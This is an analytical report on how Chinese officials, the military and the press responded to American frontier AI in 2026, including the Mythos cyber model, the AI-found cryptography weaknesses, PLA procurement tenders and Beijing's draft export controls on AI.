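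Founder Park's prediction that the best models would disappear from the market has not come true so far. Anthropic went on to sell Fable, the public counterpart of Mythos, and held back mainly the hacking ability. The need for income, which Founder Park had named as one possible reason for hope, may have outweighed the wish to keep the model scarce. By 4 November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed June's Fable 5 on a general index.

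In that narrower field, Chinese models were closer to Mythos in June than the April commentators had feared, but there is little evidence that any of them equalled it. Zhou claimed "Mythos-equivalent capabilities" for 360's whole system, not for its model, and nobody outside China has confirmed the claim. Epoch AI's October measurement of the lag in cybersecurity puts the best open model at about the level of closed models from March or April, and the British tests of GLM-5.2, released in June, found a similar lag. Mythos dates from April, but it was probably well ahead of that month's other models, because there would otherwise have been little reason to restrict it.

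A six-month lag can keep China permanently behind even if its laboratories eventually match every American advance. If an American laboratory makes an advance as large as Mythos once a year and Chinese laboratories match each one after six months, Chinese defenders have weaker tools for half of every year. If the advances come every six months, Chinese defenders are always one advance behind.

IDC's point about repairs is right for only some software. Anyone who updates Firefox, in China or the United States, gets the bug fixes that Mythos made possible. The same is true of Linux and other open-source programs once their developers publish a fix. Chinese companies are at a greater disadvantage where they have modified open-source code for their own products, because they have to work out for themselves whether a flaw affects their version.

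Suppose a Glasswing member finds a flaw in an open-source program and the developers publish a fix 20 days later. A Chinese ministry that updates its software once a month will install the fix after another 15 days on average. Those 15 days are more dangerous than the first 20, because hackers can study the published fix to find the flaw, but the ministry could avoid them by updating immediately, without anyone's permission. During the first 20 days, the ministry has to trust that the few who know about the flaw will not use it or pass it on. Glasswing membership would have helped only with those first 20 days, and a Chinese official who assumes that the NSA is among those who know will find them harder to accept than the later 15.

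So far, the damage has been smaller than feared. Martin says that vulnerability reports have reached record numbers since June, but that nobody has yet observed a matching rise in attacks. Anthropic has not managed to keep Chinese users off its other models. In September it described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. It identified two members of the group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

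### The cryptography announcement of December

At the end of 2026 American companies again knew of weaknesses that affected everyone but were still secret. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. One described a faster way for a quantum computer to solve certain problems that newer codes rely on. On 2 December the NSA and other American agencies urged a quicker move to "post-quantum" codes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the papers of 30 November, did not affect the American post-quantum standards and were no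 immediate threat to the public.

Chinese state television had covered the first of these events on 4 December. It explained that most online payments and messages use a code called RSA, which relies on multiplying two prime numbers being easy and undoing the multiplication being hard. Multiplying 17 by 23 to get 391 is simple, but ordinary computers can't find the two factors of a number hundreds of digits long. A large quantum computer could, so governments are preparing replacements, and the United States published its first standards in 2024. Some of these contain an extra algebraic structure that makes them faster, and Anthropic's paper exploited that structure.

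Wang Anyu, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told the broadcaster that the attack was theoretical and needed a quantum computer that does not exist. But he thought it showed that the main American standards had less secure foundations than people had assumed. The broadcaster then described China's programme, which has 119 candidate codes under public review. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had used a Chinese model to find more than 30 flaws in over ten of them, and a Tsinghua team had designed a code without the extra structure. Wang was cautious about the attack, but the broadcaster also used the American discovery to recommend Chinese cryptography.

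Chinese reports of the joint statement were brief and neutral. *OpenAI与Anthropic联合声明* (凤凰网科技, 2026) and *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026) summarised it the next day without quoting any Chinese official or expert. *NSA and Big Tech sound alarm over AI threat to encryption* (CGTN, 2026), from the state broadcaster's English service, had covered the earlier American warnings in much the same way.

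Hu Dingkun, a reporter at the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, went further in two articles on 7 December. Analysing the American statements of 2 December, he noticed that the agencies had used the plurals "companies" and "discoveries". He concluded that more than one company had found something, and that more would emerge beyond Anthropic's published papers. The joint statement had confirmed this by the time his article appeared. He also quoted the head of the American company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that everything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected.

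In a commentary that Xinhua republished, Hu was impressed by how quickly AI was advancing. He wrote that mathematicians had begun to complain about its effect on their subject only two or three months earlier, and that it had since helped to solve the Riemann hypothesis and moved on to codes. He criticised Washington for demanding that codes be changed without explaining the problem, which had led to rumours and a fall in the price of Bitcoin. He compared deciding what to disclose to a doctor deciding how to tell a patient about a serious illness. Unlike Zhou, he did not describe China as the victim of a gap or call for a Chinese equivalent. He wanted governments to discuss how to publish such discoveries, and hoped that AI would be used to strengthen codes.

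This case differs from Mythos because the remedy is public. A Chinese bank can adopt post-quantum encryption without knowing what the Americans found, although it can't judge how urgent the change is. But the new encryption protects only future messages. The NSA warned that attackers were already collecting encrypted material to read later, and any Chinese ministry whose old messages the United States has collected must have the same worry.

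## From assessments to plans, purchases and rules

Chinese fears about Mythos or weak encryption matter to other countries mainly if they change what China plans, buys or forbids. Outsiders can read the articles expressing these fears and China's plans, tenders and regulations, but they see very little of what happens in between.

### From the academies to the units

In principle, researchers at the AMS and the NDU study a development such as ChatGPT or the campaign against Iran and report their conclusions upwards. The CMC turns the advice it accepts into guidance, and planners set goals and funding for it in the five-year plans. Procurement offices then publish tenders, and units receive the equipment.

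Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarises PLA Daily's idealised account of this process, which People's Daily republished in January 2026. In that account, theorists draw on modern science and revise their ideas as the army tests them. Planners try to foresee disruptive technologies instead of reacting to wars, and new ways of fighting turn a technical advantage into a military one. The account is advice on how the PLA should make decisions, and the public record of how it actually makes them has large gaps.

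| Step | What is public | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the AMS and NDU | Articles, books, some tests of models | Internal reports, and who reads them |
| Politburo study sessions | Subject, date, Xi's remarks | What the experts advised |
| CMC guidance | A few rules and reorganisations | Most orders that concern AI |
| Five-year plans | The party's proposal, the national outline | The PLA's own detailed plan and its budget |
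| Tenders | Unclassified requests | Secret purchases, and what suppliers delivered |
| Units | Press reports on hospitals, warehouses and trials | How widely and how well units use AI |

The study session is the only step at which outsiders know that an expert spoke to the top leaders. In October 2018, for example, the computer scientist Gao Wen of Peking University lectured the Politburo on AI. Official accounts reported Xi's remarks at length but almost nothing of the lecture, so outsiders cannot compare Gao's advice with Xi's conclusions. The leaders' staff also choose the subject beforehand, and a session may simply announce a policy the leaders have already settled.

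The Central Military Commission's role is the hardest to trace because it publishes few of its orders. Since the purges, it has had no experienced operational commander to read the technical papers that reach it.

Leaders' decisions also shape what analysts and officers write. Xi called for faster intelligentization in 2017, and three years later PLA theorists were still working out what he had asked for and had no agreed definition of the word. An officer who writes that AI will decide future wars may likewise be supporting a decision his superiors made long before, so an article that appears shortly before a tender did not necessarily cause it.

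### Spreading AI or racing for the frontier

The AI Plus plan, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, in August 2025, sets targets for the adoption of AI agents and devices with AI built in: more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, but has no chapter on defence. The targets are a loose measure because the State Council published them without a formula for calculating adoption, so a person whose new phone has an AI assistant could count for as much as a factory that agents help to run.

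The Central Committee adopted the party's proposal for the 2026–2030 five-year plan in October 2025. In the economic chapters, the party endorses AI Plus and asks for more computing power, better data and breakthroughs in basic theory. In the defence chapter, it asks for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces, along with ways to counter an enemy's. It also wants the PLA to make better use of data and build an intelligent military system. The defence chapter does not specify a budget or which kinds of AI the PLA should use.

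Spreading AI and racing for the frontier draw on the same limited supply of chips. Chan saw no sign that China was concentrating its chips in one or two laboratories and keeping the results secret, as a government in a hurry to build the world's best model would. A government that wants AI in every workplace would spread the chips around, push prices down and welcome open-weight models.

The second policy can raise productivity more, even with a weaker model. If the best model makes its users 10 per cent more productive but only a fifth of workers use it, productivity across the whole workforce rises by 2 per cent. If a weaker model adds 8 per cent and reaches 70 per cent of workers, the rise is 5.6 per cent. This reasoning fails where the first to succeed takes everything. A hacker with a slightly weaker model may find a flaw only after it has been repaired, so the model could be worth very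 little to him.

Most of the PLA's recorded problems, such as poor data, unreliable networks and untrained officers, are problems of adoption. AI Plus was not written for soldiers, but a civilian economy with many engineers who know how to install AI would help with all three problems. Beijing is still pursuing the frontier, as the request for breakthroughs in basic theory shows. But the only numerical targets in AI Plus are for adoption, which suggests that officials expect to be judged on adoption.

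### Nine thousand requests

The CSET tender study is the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA has tried to buy. Probasco and colleagues collected announcements, statements of intent, requests for quotations and open tenders from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched these for AI keywords and used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out the relevant ones. That left more than 9,000 documents, or about twelve a day.

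The CSET team's definition is broad, covering data collection and labelling as well as hardware that might support AI, such as chips and autonomous vehicles. It excludes medical systems, so the total leaves out hospitals, where the evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek is strongest. The team usually included ambiguous requests, so some of the "algorithms" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics.

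This first study covers mainly command, intelligence, communications, hacking and targeting, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later. The requests can be very specific.

| Purpose | What a request asked for |
|---|---|
| Command | Control of more than 80 aircraft at once, over more than 320 kilometres |
| Forecasting | Predictions of how certain kinds of event will develop |
| Undersea warfare | Three-dimensional images of small underwater targets |
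| Deepfakes | A library of fake samples drawn from material in at least ten languages |
| Base security | Storage for five million faces and five million vehicles |
| Monitoring people | Recovery of deleted phone data, and checks of payment records for gambling |
| Public health | Early signs of infectious disease outbreaks, found online by a language model |
| Codebreaking or defence | Tests of encryption methods, including one Japan's government used until 2013 |

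Most targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking things, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Together they cover much of a kill chain, but not the decision to fire. Some requests for deepfake equipment were for use inside China. One was for portable systems for Tibet, and another included them alongside drones and loudspeakers for addressing the public.

Probasco and colleagues conclude that the PLA is emphasising AI that would counter American advantages, especially at sea and in space. Several requests fit this conclusion, including those for AI that detects submarines in sonar recordings. But the CSET team chose not to count requests by task, because many were vague or served several purposes, so the conclusion about emphasis rests on the impression of experienced readers. The PLA had also worried about American submarines for years before large models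 existed. A tender for AI sonar shows that the PLA has found a new tool for that problem, and need not reflect any view of how fast AI is advancing.

A few requests seem closer to current events. One asked for quick translation of Ukrainian texts, documents and images, which would help in studying the war there. The deepfake requests match the military press's interest in cognitive warfare in 2023. Other requests have little to do with the United States. Some buyers wanted to detect gambling, dangerous websites and attempts to reach foreign content, perhaps because they were worried about their own soldiers, though the documents don't always show whom the PLA meant to watch.

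The PLA wanted bids from newcomers, but many of its requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shut out the newest firms. It was asking for DeepSeek's models, but the company was founded in 2023 and was too young to meet this requirement.

### The House committees' case

Two House committees published newer procurement records in November 2026. They were mainly investigating why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models, not studying the PLA. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the findings. In the foreword, the committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee and Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee, compare the models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove.

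Their recommendations go well beyond the PLA. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports twelve, including an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. PLA notices requesting servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen help the case for these measures because they connect a customer-service tool in California with a command system in China that uses the same models.

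The notices are good evidence of which models military buyers want, but weak evidence that the developers work for the army. A PLA unit can download Qwen to an isolated network without dealing with Alibaba. Airbnb likewise told the committees that it runs Qwen on computers in the United States and has never paid a Chinese developer.

The committees have one piece of evidence about a developer's own conduct. People associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which the committees believe handles signals intelligence and hacking, visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. IANS notes that the report does not describe what the visitors discussed. They may have come to buy something, inspect the company or ask for help with hacking.

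The chairmen also argue that Beijing gives models away to make foreigners dependent on them. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The researchers were openly describing a commercial strategy, and some officials probably share it. But it fits badly with other officials' discussions that summer about whether to let foreigners have the best models at all.

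### Limits on foreign access

The commerce ministry led those discussions in June and early July 2026, with officials from the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai). The Reuters account, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people. They said officials had raised possible limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some not yet released. One of the three said officials had also discussed treating leaks or theft of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who may invest in start-ups.

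In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had suggested how such limits might work. They proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or inside China.

The rules that the commerce and science ministries proposed on 16 October were milder. The rules would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, 23 in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt, and companies that want to export open-source technology would get simplified licences. Until the final rules appear, exporters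 have to register certain transfers in advance.

The draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require exporters to get permission for the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned technologies include the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The ban on these agents is the draft's clearest link to the armed forces, since it would stop a supplier from selling a foreign army the agents it had built for the PLA.

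Rong Zhihui (荣智慧), a journalist at the Chinese magazine 南风窗, gives the thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). A large model needs permission if it meets any one of several conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A common way to estimate the first figure is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens, then by six. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The threshold is about 30 times the total for that training run, which alarmed investors in January 2025. The third condition is the easiest to meet and the least stable. A model could rank tenth in October and need a licence, then drop to eleventh in December because another developer released a better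 one.

The conditions for agents are less demanding. Under one, an agent would need a licence if it can break a job into 20 or more linked steps and complete at least 90 per cent of them. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten and the agent cannot retry, it will complete all 20 only 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), so the condition would apply to agents that are still too unreliable to depend on.

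In practice the exemption for published technology matters more than the thresholds. By Rong Zhihui's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, but only ERNIE is wholly closed. The controls would mainly affect companies that sell or license unpublished technology, install it abroad or come under foreign ownership.

### The threats behind the rules

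The rules respond to at least two fears. The first is that Chinese technology will leave the country with the company that made it. Manus, a Chinese start-up that built a popular AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Researchers at Fudan University called relocations like Manus's "bathing" before going abroad, because the company first washes off its Chinese identity.

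The second fear is misuse. The ministries want to ban exports of AI that writes and alters malicious software, and to require licences for AI that helps find software flaws. The commerce ministry said such systems could threaten critical infrastructure and national security. Two of the people who described the summer meetings said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China.

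A Chinese export control would not reduce that danger, because Mythos is an American model. It could stop a foreign government or criminal from obtaining a Chinese equivalent and using it against Chinese banks. It could also reserve for Beijing's use any software flaws that a Chinese model finds. The ministries give only the defensive reason, but the rule would serve both purposes equally well.

In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. In the first, the developer publishes it as usual, and the government tightens its checks only on later models. In the second, ministries and large state companies get it first to repair their own systems, trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually receives a weakened version. In the third, the state keeps the model for itself, and outsiders hear only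 rumours of it.

The writers disagreed about how likely each outcome was. One gave the staged release 65 per cent, arguing that the benefits of openness are spread thinly while the security services would feel the harm directly. Another gave staged release and immediate publication 45 per cent each, because Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had both been released without visible interference. Irene Zhang thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45 per cent. She pointed to China's history of hidden weapons programmes and noted that a model is easier to conceal than a mine or a factory.

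The first scenario has since come closest to happening. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model, which anyone can download, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as the first version of Mythos. The chairmen conclude that China is no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking, but their own example implies a five-month lag and covers only one kind of skill. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cybersecurity was longer.

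The October draft could still push Beijing towards the second scenario. Even a simplified licence would give officials a chance to examine a model before its developer publishes it. Publication had not stopped by early November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, nineteen days after the registration requirement began. It is not publicly known whether Moonshot had registered anything.

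### Whether the perceptions came first

Dates are the easiest evidence to check when tracing whether a view led to a decision. A view that appeared after the decision can't have caused it, and an earlier one may not have influenced it either.

The PLA's commitment to AI predates large models. In its national AI plan of July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out, the State Council already called for AI to support command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment. AlphaGo's victory in 2016 may have prompted the plan, but Chinese planners also had reason to respond to the AI strategy that the Obama administration published that October. On the civilian side, Premier Li Qiang announced an AI Plus campaign in March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1. Excitement over R1 therefore cannot have produced the idea, although it may have encouraged officials to set higher targets.

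The leaders' public statements don't show that the war in Iran changed their timetable for military AI. PLA Daily's commentary in April called for faster adoption, but in July Xi still asked for an intelligent military system only "gradually", and the party had already written that goal into its October 2025 proposal. The war may still have affected secret orders or the next round of tenders, which outsiders would not see for some time.

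Probasco and colleagues found requests for DeepSeek's models among documents from 2023 and 2024, before R1 came out, though reports in 2025 often treated the PLA's tenders as a response to R1. R1 probably does explain why so many tenders named DeepSeek in 2025, when PLA buyers could have named several other Chinese models.

In May 2026 the PLA required models to work offline, which rules out Claude and the main GPT models. American open-weight models would have met that requirement, so it doesn't fully explain the preference for Chinese models. Official pressure to buy domestic technology or better performance in Chinese may also have contributed.

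Monthly counts would allow a better test. If the PLA published 300 AI tenders in January and 20 more each month than the month before, it would publish 520 in December whether or not a famous model came out in June. Only a rise above that trend would suggest that the model had made a difference, and even then a new budget might be the reason. The CSET team's documents are dated, but the team has not published monthly counts.

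The timing makes the Manus affair a likelier cause of the export controls than Mythos, because Beijing was investigating the Meta deal by early 2026 and Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. The Manus affair can explain the controls on agents and on changes of ownership, but not the listing of software that writes malicious code or looks for vulnerabilities. Fear of Mythos fits those items much better, and it also better fits the timing of the summer meetings.

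Other explanations are also plausible. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any country. The ministry would say this in any case, but neither Manus nor Mythos explains the items on solar panels and gene therapy. Chinese officials may also have borrowed from an American export rule of January 2025, which set its threshold at the same 10²⁶ calculations and also exempted models whose weights were public. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025.

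Most likely, Beijing would have extended its catalogue to AI anyway, but did so sooner because of Manus and added the items on hacking because of Mythos. The public comment period closed on 15 November. If the ministries drop the thresholds for size and ranking from the final list but keep the hacking tools, they were probably more worried about misuse than about losing companies like Manus. If they keep the thresholds and drop the hacking tools, the opposite is probably true.
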